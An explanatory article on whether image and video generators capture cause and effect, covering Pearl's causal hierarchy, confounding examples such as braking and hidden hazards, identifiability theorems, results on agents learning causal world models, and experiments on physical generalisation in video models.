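# Causal reasoning in generative image and video models, and what it means for robotics, autonomous driving and medical diagnosis

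## What it means for an image or video model to capture causes

Image and video generators are machine-learning models that produce pictures or footage from a text description, a starting image or a command. From very large collections of existing images and clips, they first learn which things appear together and which frames tend to follow which. To capture causes, a model must also respond correctly when something in a scene changes: its output should show the effects of that change and leave everything else the same. The subject belongs partly to computer vision and partly to causal inference, the branch of statistics and computer science that studies when data can support conclusions about cause and effect. It matters wherever people want to base decisions on generated pictures, especially in robotics, autonomous driving and medical diagnosis.

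*A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which a video model fails to capture a cause. The researchers used a 3D graphics program with a physics simulator to build a row of dominoes that forks into two branches. After the first push, the dominoes fell along both branches. When the researchers moved one critical domino, the chain stopped before the fork. They then gave the first frame of each version to Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, an openly available model that generates video from a starting image, usually guided by a text prompt. In both resulting videos, most of the dominoes beyond the fork fell. The model had reproduced what rows of dominoes usually do, despite the gap left by the moved domino. Li and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a type of error, so it does not show how often the error occurs.

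Realistic footage can have the same fault. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, describe a model that renders a car braking hard with convincing motion, then produces nearly the same video when the prompt changes to gentle braking. Nobody watching either clip alone would notice the problem, but an engineer could not use the two clips to compare hard and gentle braking.

The expectation that video models would do better dates from February 2024, when OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* introduced the company's video model Sora and presented scaling up such models as a promising path towards general-purpose simulators of the physical world. OpenAI pointed to abilities that nobody had built in, such as keeping track of objects while they are out of sight and making brush strokes stay on a painter's canvas. It also admitted that Sora got many basic interactions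 wrong, such as glass shattering. The present dispute is over the word "simulator". Engineers use simulators to find out what would happen under changes that nobody has filmed, and realistic footage is weak evidence that a model can do this.

### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about cause and effect into three kinds. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note on Pearl's scheme, matches them with seeing, doing and imagining.

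An association question is about which events occur together, such as how likely the last domino in a row is to fall given that the first has tipped. With enough footage, anyone can answer it by counting. An intervention question is about what happens if we change something, such as whether the last domino still falls if somebody slides the fifth aside before the push. Old clips of unbroken rows don't directly show this. A counterfactual question is about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different. If the whole row fell in a clip, we can ask whether the last domino would have fallen had the fifth stood two centimetres to the left, with the same push, table and slight crookedness in the row.

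These kinds of question form a hierarchy. Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions, and anyone who can answer those can also answer questions about association. Mathematicians have proved that the reverse does not hold in general. Even experiments are not enough to answer counterfactual questions because, as *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* points out, researchers who have treated a group of patients with a drug cannot repeat the experiment on the same patients without it.

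### Structural causal models and the do-operator

Pearl defined the three kinds precisely using the structural causal model, which computes each variable from its direct causes and an independent noise term: xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ). Here paᵢ ("parents") stands for the direct causes of xᵢ, and uᵢ for everything else that affects xᵢ but is not in the model.

*VACT* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing video generators, uses the example of an object thrown into a swimming pool. The object's density determines whether it sinks, and its density, size and speed together determine whether it makes a splash. The splash causes ripples, which make the water sparkle. The causal graph has no arrow from size to sinking, because a dense object sinks whatever its size. For simplicity, Yang and colleagues make every variable a yes or a no and drop the noise terms.

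An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to x from outside and so cuts X off from its usual causes. Formally, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, one deletes the equation for X, puts the constant x in its place and leaves all the other equations as they were. Suppose somebody stirs the pool with a stick. That is do(ripples = yes). The water sparkles, since the equation for sparkling still holds. But whereas ripples in a video make a recent splash more likely, ripples from the stick are no evidence of one:

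P(splash | ripples) > P(splash), while P(splash | do(ripples)) = P(splash).

The vertical bar in P(y | x) means "given that we observe", and much of the trouble with visual generators comes from reading P(y | x) as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when we intervene to set x.

A counterfactual adds one requirement to an intervention, which is to keep the noise values that distinguish this case from others (*The Causal Description Gap*, 2026). A counterfactual image shows how a particular subject would have looked had a stated attribute been different. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) considers a collection of portraits in which the older people are mostly men and the younger ones mostly women. Suppose a program edits a photograph of one of the women to make her older. Age turns hair grey, so her hair may have to change. Age does not affect gender, but a program that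 follows the correlations in the collection can turn her into a man. A correct edit changes only her age and the features that age affects, and she should still be recognisable.

### A worked example: braking and hidden hazards

Suppose a company has logged 1,000 short driving scenes. In 200 of them, the driver notices a hazard outside the dashboard camera's view, such as a cyclist closing in from the side.

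| Hidden hazard | Driver's action | Scenes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Brakes | 180 | 18 |
| Yes | Does not brake | 20 | 16 |
| No | Brakes | 40 | 0 |
| No | Does not brake | 760 | 0 |

Someone who has only the camera footage, the driver's action and the result would count as follows:

- P(collision | brake) = 18/220 = 8.2%
- P(collision | no brake) = 16/780 = 2.1%

Scenes with braking have four times as many collisions as scenes without it, because drivers brake when they see danger. A hazard is present in 82% of the scenes with braking and in under 3% of those without. The hazard is a confounder, a common cause of two variables (here braking and collisions) that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

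To find the effect of braking itself, imagine that something outside the driver's control sets the brake in every scene. The hazard is then present in 20% of scenes whichever way the brake is set. With a hazard, 18 of 180 braking scenes end in a collision, or 10%, and 16 of 20 scenes without braking, or 80%. Assuming that the hazard is the only common cause, the calculation is

- P(collision | do(brake)) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0% = 2%
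- P(collision | do(no brake)) = 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 0% = 16%

So braking cuts the risk to an eighth. But a video generator trained on this log, with the footage and the driver's action as input, would show a crash in 8.2% of the futures with braking and 2.1% of those without if it learned perfectly. A planning program that picks the action with fewer generated crashes would then choose not to brake. Another million scenes from the same drivers and camera would only make the two figures more precise.

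A visible hazard would remove the problem. The generator could then treat scenes with a cyclist and scenes without one separately, and within each group the observed rates are already the right ones: 10% against 80% with the cyclist, zero either way without. Averaging over how common the hazard is gives back the 2% and the 16%. The general formula, for a confounder Z that the data record, is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

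It holds only if Z includes everything that affects both the action and the outcome, and if the data contain both actions for every value of Z. The invented log has only 20 scenes in which a driver meets a hazard and does not brake. A company could also remove Z's effect on braking by applying the brakes at random, but nobody would do that on a public road.

It is harder still to answer the counterfactual question of whether braking would have prevented one of the 16 collisions in which the driver saw a hazard and did not brake. Even someone who knows where every hazard was cannot determine the exact probability. Of all hazard scenes, 80% end in a collision without braking and 10% with it. If every scene that ends in a collision with braking would also end in one without it, an eighth of the collisions without braking would have happened anyway. If none of them would, braking would have prevented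 every collision that happened without it. The probability that braking would have prevented the collision is therefore between 87.5% and 100%.

Confounding can also mislead in the opposite direction. Bareinboim and colleagues construct an example in which doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with natural resistance to the disease develop. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive but only 32% of untreated patients do. However, if everybody took the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

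### How generators learn and how conditions enter

None of these distinctions plays a part in the usual training of a visual generator. Most image and video generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a real picture or clip, and the network has to recover the clean original. Sora does this on compressed video cut into small blocks of space and time, as OpenAI describes it. Write x for the clean clip, x̃ for the noisy one, t for the amount of noise and c for whatever accompanies the clip, such as a caption. Training then adjusts the network's estimate x̂ so as to make the average of

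‖x − x̂(x̃, t, c)‖²

as small as possible. This error is the denoising loss (some models estimate the added noise instead of the clean clip, which comes to much the same). To make a new video, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. Researchers also compute the denoising loss on finished clips, as a rough measure of how unlikely a model finds them. It is rough partly because a busy scene is harder to clean up than a plain one, however ordinary both may be.

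An autoregressive generator builds its output one piece at a time, each a frame or a smaller visual unit. It assigns probabilities to the next piece based on the pieces so far, and training raises the probability of the piece that actually came next. Both methods train the model to match its training data. The survey *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as learning by passive observation. The model does not act on anything during training, so it cannot find out what its own actions would have changed.

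Users control a generator through conditions, which are extra inputs that its prediction depends on. A text prompt becomes numbers that the network uses as it generates. An image-to-video model also receives the first frame and generates the frames that follow. An action-conditioned model takes commands such as steering or gripper motion as input. Many researchers call action-conditioned models world models, a term for models that predict how an environment will change, often given an agent's actions.

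Each kind of conditioning input leaves out some information. A first frame fixes the layout of a street but not the speed of the cars, so Cai and colleagues describe the car's speed and the camera's behaviour in the text. The frame doesn't show an object's mass either. Text can also reveal too much. Wang and colleagues observe that if the prompt mentions a falling apple, it becomes unclear whether the apple falls because of the physics of the scene or because of the prompt. Cai and colleagues guard against this by describing only the action and leaving out its result.

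Then there is the vertical bar. Wang and colleagues write the task of a video world model as

P(Oₜ₊₁ | O₁, …, Oₜ, Aₜ),

the probability of the next frame given the frames so far and the current action. That is an association. Typing "brake" into an action-conditioned model feels like an intervention, and it does set the model's input from outside. What comes back is the model's estimate of what followed when drivers braked, which is the 8.2% of the invented log unless the frames reveal why they braked.

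*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025) uses "intervention" in this looser sense, to mean a prediction from inputs that are made up rather than recorded. The paper acknowledges that such inputs may be out of distribution (outside the range or combinations of conditions in the training data), in which case one can only hope that the model generalises well enough to predict correctly. For instance, the model may predict that an edited patch of the image will stay fixed in the frame, like dirt on the camera lens, when it should move with the object beneath it.

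### Two meanings of "causal"

In engineering papers on video, "causal" refers to the order of frames rather than to cause and effect. "Causal" video generation means that each frame can depend on earlier frames but not on later ones. Attention is the mechanism a network uses to draw on other parts of a sequence while computing one part. With "causal" attention, each frame draws only on itself and earlier frames. Wang and colleagues contrast this design with bidirectional attention, in which every frame can draw on every other.

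Causal attention is useful for video that must respond to a player or a driver, because such video cannot depend on frames that do not exist yet. But the order of events does not show what causes what. In street footage, people get out their umbrellas before a downpour, so a model with causal attention can use the umbrellas to predict the rain, even though removing them would not stop it. From here on, "causal" refers to cause and effect unless the text says otherwise.

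### Three tests of causal competence

A single video seldom shows whether a model would have responded to a different input, so the natural test is to compare two videos that differ in one respect. Li and colleagues run their simulator with and without a change, have the generator continue the first frame of each run, and compare the motion in the simulated pair with the motion in the generated pair.

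Li and colleagues test whether a model changes what should change and keeps what should stay the same. Their "Effect" measure tests whether motion that the altered domino should stop does stop, and whether motion that it should set off appears. Their "Preserve" measure tests whether anything that moves the same way in both simulated runs also does so in both generated ones. Each measure means little without the other, because a model that never responded to the change would still leave the rest of the scene undisturbed, and a model that generated a new scene each time would always produce some difference.

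The remaining test is whether the response holds up under conditions absent from the training data. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) connects causal representations with predictions that stay stable when the viewpoint, the appearance of objects or the surroundings change. A model can do well on familiar scenes by relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without causing it. For example, it might predict that every row of dominoes falls to the end, even when one has been moved too far away to be hit. This is the hardest of the three tests to apply to commercial systems, because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. OpenAI's report on Sora, for example, omits implementation details. Researchers can instead train their own model on footage they control, or build scenes so unusual that nobody is likely to have filmed them.

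## What observed images and videos can and cannot determine about causes

Comparing pairs of videos can reveal whether a trained model responds correctly to a change. Whether footage contains enough information to learn the correct response is a separate, largely mathematical question. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions together determine it uniquely. If it is not identifiable, more data of the same kind will not help. In the invented braking log, the effect of braking was identifiable only for someone who knew where the hazards were.

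### The causal hierarchy theorem

Knowing exactly how often every combination of events occurs is almost never enough to determine the result of every possible experiment. Knowing all those results is almost never enough to answer every counterfactual question, which asks what would have happened if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this result, known as the causal hierarchy theorem, for structural causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

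The proof for the step from observation to intervention takes any such model and constructs a second one that produces the same observations but reacts differently to some intervention. Where variables correlate, the second model can have a single hidden variable that sets all the others directly. In an animated film, for example, a hammer seems to smash a vase, but the animator drew both, so erasing the hammer from one frame would not change the vase in the next.

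A lack of correlation doesn't show whether there is a causal effect either. In another of their examples, half of the patients take a treatment, half recover, and recovery is independent of treatment. The treatment may be useless, but the records would be the same if giving it to everyone raised recovery from 50% to 75%, provided that the patients it would save would never choose to take it.

"Almost never" here means that a structural causal model drawn at random, under any smooth probability distribution, has zero probability of being one where the lower kind of data settles all the higher questions. Exceptions exist for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, for instance when Y always copies X. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related theorem using topology instead of probability. It shows that, without assumptions, substantive causal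 inference is possible only in a "meager" set of models, which is a topological term for one kind of negligible set. Neither theorem measures how common the exceptions are in the physical world, because the laws of nature were not drawn at random.

### Two machines that no experiment can tell apart

A small example illustrates the gap between experiments and counterfactuals. In each run, an operator sets a switch on a machine at random, and the machine then shakes a coin under an opaque cup and lifts the cup. Let X be the switch (0 for off, 1 for on), U the side that lands face up under the cup (0 for tails, 1 for heads) and Y the side that shows when the cup lifts. X and U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

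In machine A the switch does nothing, so Y = U. In machine B, setting the switch to "on" makes a hidden lever turn the coin over before the cup lifts, so Y = X xor U, where "xor" gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Switch (X) | Under the cup (U) | Machine A shows | Machine B shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Tails | Tails | Tails |
| Off | Heads | Heads | Heads |
| On | Tails | Tails | Heads |
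| On | Heads | Heads | Tails |

All four rows are equally likely, so in both machines each combination of switch setting and visible side appears in a quarter of the runs, and footage of the two looks the same. A trial does not distinguish them either, because P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) are both one half for each machine.

In one clip, the switch was off and the coin showed heads (X = 0, Y = 1). With either machine, the coin must have landed heads under the cup. If the switch had been on, machine A would still have shown heads, but machine B would have shown tails.

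*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses this pair of models in a proof, and Bareinboim and colleagues credit Pearl with a similar pair. The data are compatible with any answer from 0 to 100%. For example, if a loose wire connected the lever in only 30% of runs, the footage and the trial results would again be the same, but the probability of heads would be 70%. In the braking log, by contrast, knowing the hazards' locations confined the answer to a narrow range.

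A generator trained on either machine's footage can produce flawless clips of new runs, with heads half the time. But that footage is not enough to determine what an existing clip would have shown if the switch had been on. A camera under the cup would provide the missing information, while even a million more clips of the outside would not.

### Photographs with perfect labels

Pan and Bareinboim extended the theorem to images. They model a photograph in two stages. First, labelled features such as age, gender and hair colour take their values. Then a function turns these and unlabelled features, such as a smile, into pixels. They generously assume that the labelled features can be read from the image without error, so every training image has perfect labels. They prove that even then the distribution of counterfactual images is almost never identifiable, so two generators can match the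 labelled collection exactly and still edit the same photograph differently.

One example is a collection of portraits in which the older people are mostly men. Suppose that 40% of the older people have grey hair and 20% of the younger ones do. One explanation is that age turns hair grey. Another is that age has no effect on hair, and a hidden factor determined the sitters' ages and also affected their hair colour. Both explanations would produce the same photographs. If a program makes a young man without grey hair look older, his hair should turn grey with 40% probability under the first explanation and never under the second.

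Biology rules out the second explanation, and a causal diagram can give the program that knowledge. The diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and marks pairs of variables that share a hidden cause. Here it has an arrow from age to hair colour, and a mark between age and gender because the collection happens to link them. Since no arrow leads from age to gender, editing age should not change gender.

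The diagram is not enough to settle what happens to the hair, because it records that age affects hair colour but not how one person's hair at 30 relates to the same person's hair at 70. If the two are unrelated, a young man without grey hair has a 40% chance of turning grey, the same as anyone else who is old, and a young man who is already grey has a 60% chance of losing his grey hair as he ages. If grey hair always stays grey, ageing only has to raise the share of grey-haired men from 20% to 40%. The extra 20 percentage points must come from the 80% who were not grey before, so the probability that a young man without grey hair turns grey falls to 25%. Both versions fit the photographs and the diagram. Without an assumption about how hair at the two ages is related, that probability can be anywhere from 25% to 50%.

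We can infer even less about unlabelled features. Suppose that half of the people in each age group smile. Age may have no effect on smiling, or changing a person's age may always reverse whether they smile, so that a young man who smiles would not smile if he were old. Both possibilities fit these proportions and the diagram, as in the coin machine example, with age as the switch.

Pan and Bareinboim therefore aim for a weaker goal than the exact counterfactual. The user names a "care set" of labelled features that matter, and the program must keep its answers about them within the range that the data and the diagram allow. That range is a single value for gender and an interval for hair. The requirement doesn't cover the smile unless somebody labels it.

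### What real training data add

Bareinboim and colleagues warn that their theorem does not mean causes can never be learned from data. It applies when somebody has only the lower kind of data and makes no further assumptions, but researchers usually do make some. A common one is faithfulness, which implies that causal effects do not happen to cancel out in a way that hides them from the correlations. With such assumptions, observational data can often reveal parts of a causal diagram, but the assumptions may be false. In machine B, the switch affects the coin but does not correlate with the side that shows, so anyone who relied on faithfulness would wrongly conclude that the switch did nothing.

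Video collections also contain more than passive observation, because they show many people pushing, dropping and cutting things. But not everything a person does on camera counts as an intervention. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) sets much the same conditions as those that applied to the braking log: the action and the outcome must have no hidden common cause, and each action must have some chance of occurring in each state. A toddler who knocks over towers of blocks comes close to meeting these conditions, but a cook who takes a pan off the heat because it smells of burning does not. Even footage of the best experiments cannot determine the answer to the coin machine's counterfactual question.

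In some scenes, physics provides a better way around the theorem. The theorem allows for hidden variables that differ from case to case, but a camera above a billiard table captures nearly everything that determines where the balls will go. If the whole state is visible and each state leads to exactly one next state, no hidden noise distinguishes one case from another, so a counterfactual is just a prediction from an altered starting state. Bareinboim and colleagues accept that where scientists can work out the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, they can compute the answer to any causal question.

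Footage of moving balls cannot rule out an unseen cause, since a cartoon could look the same, so we have to assume there isn't one. To predict what would happen if the scene were altered, a model needs either clips that cover the altered state or a law that extends to it. Mass, friction, a driver's intentions and the tissue under a patient's skin are all hard or impossible to see. The model must also work out which objects and properties the pixels represent, such as balls and their speeds. Kori and Russo treat this as a separate identification problem, in which some ambiguity is harmless. For example, two models may store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots and still make the same predictions.

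Text relaxes a different premise, that the learner has no outside causal knowledge. A caption such as "the glass broke because the cat pushed it" directly supplies an arrow of the diagram. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that written explanations enabled agents to generalise correctly outside their training data, even when that data was perfectly confounded, so that the examples alone could not separate the competing hypotheses. But captions are usually no more detailed than a diagram, so one like "age turns hair grey" does not narrow the range of 25% to 50%.

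### Learning to experiment by watching

The main result of Lampinen and colleagues assumes that the learner can act after training. Suppose the training data are records of an expert who intervenes on every variable in an unfamiliar system, then uses the findings to reach a goal. An agent can learn this routine just by imitating the records. When it applies the routine to a new system, its own interventions provide the causal information about that system that the records lacked.

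Lampinen and colleagues tested this on systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links and strengths in every episode. The agent could intervene for five steps, then had to make a named variable as large as possible. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent still earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than they matched four simpler rules, including one that repeated whichever action had produced the highest value and one that relied on correlations. Follow-up experiments confirmed that the agent had to intervene at test time, not just observe.

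In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. Agents learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations not seen in training. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, also generalised strategies for experimenting from a few worked examples with explanations in its prompt.

The agents had learned how to discover causes, but that didn't mean they knew the causes in a system they had never interacted with. They had also learned from an expert's well-chosen experiments, which are rare in ordinary footage. This is the most encouraging result for robots because they can experiment, unlike a generator that turns one starting frame into a clip.

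### What a capable agent must have learned

Another group of theorems starts from performance. If an agent does well under enough different conditions, something follows about what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that receives some information, makes one decision and then gets a score. A doctor who sorts patients by risk is an example. The main assumptions are these:

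- The environment consists of finitely many variables, including all common causes, though the agent need not observe them all.
- The decision does not affect the environment, just as a risk rating does not by itself change the illness.
- The best decision depends on how probable the different states of the environment are.

The conditions then shift because someone intervenes on one or more variables, or picks at random between several interventions. The agent knows which shift has occurred. In the paper's example, the doctor moves to a ward where all patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and the agent's expected score.

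Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under all such shifts, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a full causal model of everything that influences the score, except in finely tuned cases. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstructed model is approximate. It may lack weak causal links, and the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose that a "high risk" rating scores 3 points more than "low risk" on average under one shift, and 1 point less under another. If the first shift occurs with probability p and the second otherwise, the expected advantage of "high risk" is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. An optimal agent therefore switches to "high risk" when p exceeds one quarter, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the average gain under the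 first shift is three times the average loss under the second. If the scoring rule is known, enough of these switching points determine the probabilities and the causal diagram.

This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because decisions under many interventions already carry information about interventions. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify, so it cannot adapt to all these shifts. Unless further assumptions hold, this limit applies to a diagnostic program trained only on findings and diagnoses from one hospital.

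Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace new conditions with new goals. Their agent sees the complete state of an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, in which it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made up of as many as n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then compute an estimate P̂ with

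|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = ½ and a perfect agent (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.05 when n = 201. For an agent half as successful as the best possible one, the error is still at most 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps.

The method works like a series of bets. The agent must try an action many times and commit in advance to either "at most k of these tries will lead to the target state" or "more than k will". The value of k at which its choice switches shows how often it acts as if the action works. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely on some goals.

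This theorem does not apply to agents that must reach every goal with their very next action. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, so it makes the same choice whether two actions have 90% and 60% chances of success or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if the agent always chooses the best action for such goals, its choices reveal nothing about the size of any single probability.

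The recovered model also contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 theorem. It gives the probability of the next state after each action, but usually not which of two things that change at the same moment causes the other. If a lamp and its reflection in a window always light up in the same frame, an agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. But if somebody covered the window, the agent would need to know this to predict that the lamp would stay lit.

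### Average performance and partial views

Both theorems rest on assumptions that real systems seldom meet, and later work relaxes them. Kori and Russo cite a 2025 paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan that extends the 2024 result to decisions that affect the environment. Nayebi requires the agent to do well only on average across the goals and allows it to choose at random. An outsider can still recover the transition probabilities approximately. These probabilities describe the effects of interventions if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside, which Nayebi must assume. They still don't determine counterfactuals, as the coin machine shows, unless the environment has no randomness, as on the billiard table.

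Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the environment, a case Richens and colleagues had left open. Yes-or-no bets are no longer enough to recover the probabilities, because an agent should bet the same way whether an outcome has a 60% or a 90% chance. If the agent instead chooses between betting on the outcome and entering lotteries with various known odds, its choices reveal the probability.

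Good performance also requires memory. Suppose a ball has rolled behind one of two screens, and the current frame looks the same either way. An agent that bets well on where the ball will reappear must remember which screen the ball rolled behind.

### Why this does not settle the case for video generators

None of these theorems shows that a video generator has a causal model, because they apply to agents that choose actions and do well across a wide range of shifts or goals. Ordinary training lowers a generator's denoising loss on recorded clips, but a low loss does not limit how large its errors can be after an intervention, as in the braking log example.

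Engineers can make a generator part of an agent, for instance by having a planning program choose between the futures it generates. The theorems could then apply to the whole system, if someone shows that it performs well enough. Even then, the causal information might be in the planner or elsewhere instead of the generator. Richens and colleagues note that their theorem proves that the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

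Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their main result, showing that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under these shifts. An agent that decides badly under them therefore either lacks such a model or doesn't use it properly.

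## What video generators learn from footage

To find out what video generators have learned, researchers have trained them on simulated footage with known physical laws, measured the likelihood that generators assign to real footage played backwards, and examined a network's internal activations while it removes noise. They use these methods because the theorems about capable agents do not establish what an ordinary video generator has learned, and a single finished clip is little more informative.

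### Training on simulated motion

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained diffusion models from scratch on clips from a two-dimensional physics simulator, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The clips showed one ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a thrown ball falling in an arc. In the main comparison, the models had 22.5 million to 310 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the training sets contained 30,000 to 3 million clips. Each model received the first three frames of a new clip, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the rest. A program then compared the speeds of the generated balls with those in the simulator.

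As with the billiard table, predicting what follows from an altered starting speed here amounts to answering a question about an intervention.

Within the training range of speeds and sizes, the models did almost perfectly. For a ball at constant speed, the 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips had an average error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 when speeds are measured in the simulator's own clips. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably help. Outside the range, a model with 89.5 million parameters had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 clips, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

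The law in question is simple: the ball keeps its speed. To find out what the models had learned instead, Kang and colleagues left a gap in the training data. They trained one model only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When the opening frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball tended to slow down or speed up until it resembled the training clips. With a narrower gap, it mostly kept its speed. In collisions, errors were likewise small for new combinations of speeds surrounded by familiar ones, and large for combinations outside them.

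Another experiment trained models on balls moving at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and tested them on slower balls. A model trained only on balls moving from left to right made the slow balls move too fast. A second model, trained on the same clips and their mirror images, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction just after the opening frames. Kang and colleagues conclude that outside the training range, the models imitate the most similar training clips instead of applying a general rule.

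They also tested which features count most towards that similarity. They trained one model on red balls and blue squares. When given frames of a blue ball, the model turned it into a blue square, and it likewise turned a red square into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test clips. Comparing the features in pairs showed that the model was most likely to preserve colour, followed by size, speed and then shape.

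The training clips in that experiment fit two rules equally well: objects keep their shape, and blue objects are squares. The model learned the second rule, a shortcut based on color.

Scale did help with new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene showed a red ball and four of eight other types of object, such as jars, bars and walls of balls, falling and colliding. That allows 70 combinations, ten of which Kang and colleagues kept for testing. When the model had trained on 6 combinations, people judged 67% of its clips of new combinations physically implausible. That fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. A smaller model trained on all 60 did worse, at 24%. The number of training clips also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of variety from that of volume. However, in the experiments that left a gap in the training speeds,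 restoring a few of the missing speeds improved the results without adding clips, which suggests that variety itself matters.

### What pretraining adds

Kang and colleagues trained their models only on coloured shapes, whereas generators in general use first train on huge collections of real video. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with six such pretrained models, including Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, the model that generated dominoes falling beyond a gap. They trained each model further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. They also gave the models the ceiling's movement as input, but the training objective did not refer to any physical law. Before this extra training, none of the six produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

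A real pendulum takes slightly longer over a wide swing than over a narrow one. Its period is approximately

T(θ₀) ≈ Tₙ(1 + θ₀²/16),

where θ₀ is the largest angle of the swing in radians and Tₙ is the period of a very small swing. The period at 60° is 7.1% longer than at 10°. This effect was barely present in the training clips, where the part of the motion that depends on it made up 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Yet five of the six models reproduced it after receiving two seconds of a true swing.

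Wan also worked for pendulum lengths outside its training range. The lamps in training had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and Li, Wang and colleagues tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. The lengths implied by the timing of Wan's swings had a median error of at most 6.3%. The nearest training lengths were 14–17% away, so the model was not simply copying the most similar lamp.

Two small models trained from scratch on the same clips show how much pretraining contributed. On lamps like those in training, their errors were about half as large as Wan's. But when the first frame showed a lamp held at a steep angle, the small models could not preserve its shape, and when it showed three hanging objects, they merged the objects into one. Kang and colleagues' results therefore cannot be assumed to hold for pretrained models. However, Wan's original training footage may include things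 that swing widely, so a test unlike the lamp clips may still resemble something the model has seen.

The lamp clips also avoid the problem in the invented braking log. Nothing in a room affects an earthquake, so the ceiling's movement and the lamp's share no hidden cause, and each clip works like an experiment. When Li, Wang and colleagues halved, replaced or stopped the shaking partway through, the lamp in Wan's videos followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases, compared with 27 for the weakest model.

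In training, each lamp's length was given as a number that always matched its picture, so the models could have learned the timing from either. When the researchers supplied wrong numbers that should have changed the period by 17%, the period in Wan's videos changed by a median of 0.31%, so Wan had learned to rely on the picture. As with the blue ball, the training data fit two rules, but this time the model learned the one that still worked when the two gave different results.

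Some bad clips resulted from missing information about motion, rather than from a physical law the model had failed to learn. A single frame shows position but not speed. When HunyuanVideo-1.5 was given one frame of a lamp held at 60°, it left the lamp motionless in mid-air. When it was given two seconds of a swing ending in the same position, it made the lamp swing at once, and the period lengthened as it should. Wang and colleagues explain that large video generators usually keep no separate record of a scene's state, such as speeds, and treat the frames so far as the state. Only Wan reproduced the longer period from a single frame, and only with three of four sets of starting noise.

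Brief events were harder to learn than steady ones. Li, Wang and colleagues also trained Wan on videos of a block rocking on the floor. A real block loses some rotational speed each time it hits the floor, but the block in the generated videos lost only 31% as much as it should have. Many of the causes that matter most in robotics and driving are brief contacts like these.

### Plausible clips in the wrong proportions

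Kang and colleagues measured errors one clip at a time. A generator can also produce clips that each look right but occur in the wrong proportions, even within the training range. *Mechanisms of Misgeneralization in Physical Sequence Modeling* (Nishi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with diffusion models that generate the coordinates of moving objects instead of video. In one experiment, the training data were paths through a maze, with lengths spread evenly between 3.80 and 4.65 units. The model produced recognisable paths, but they were too long on average. In another, a model trained on the motion of a double pendulum generated too many high-energy swings.

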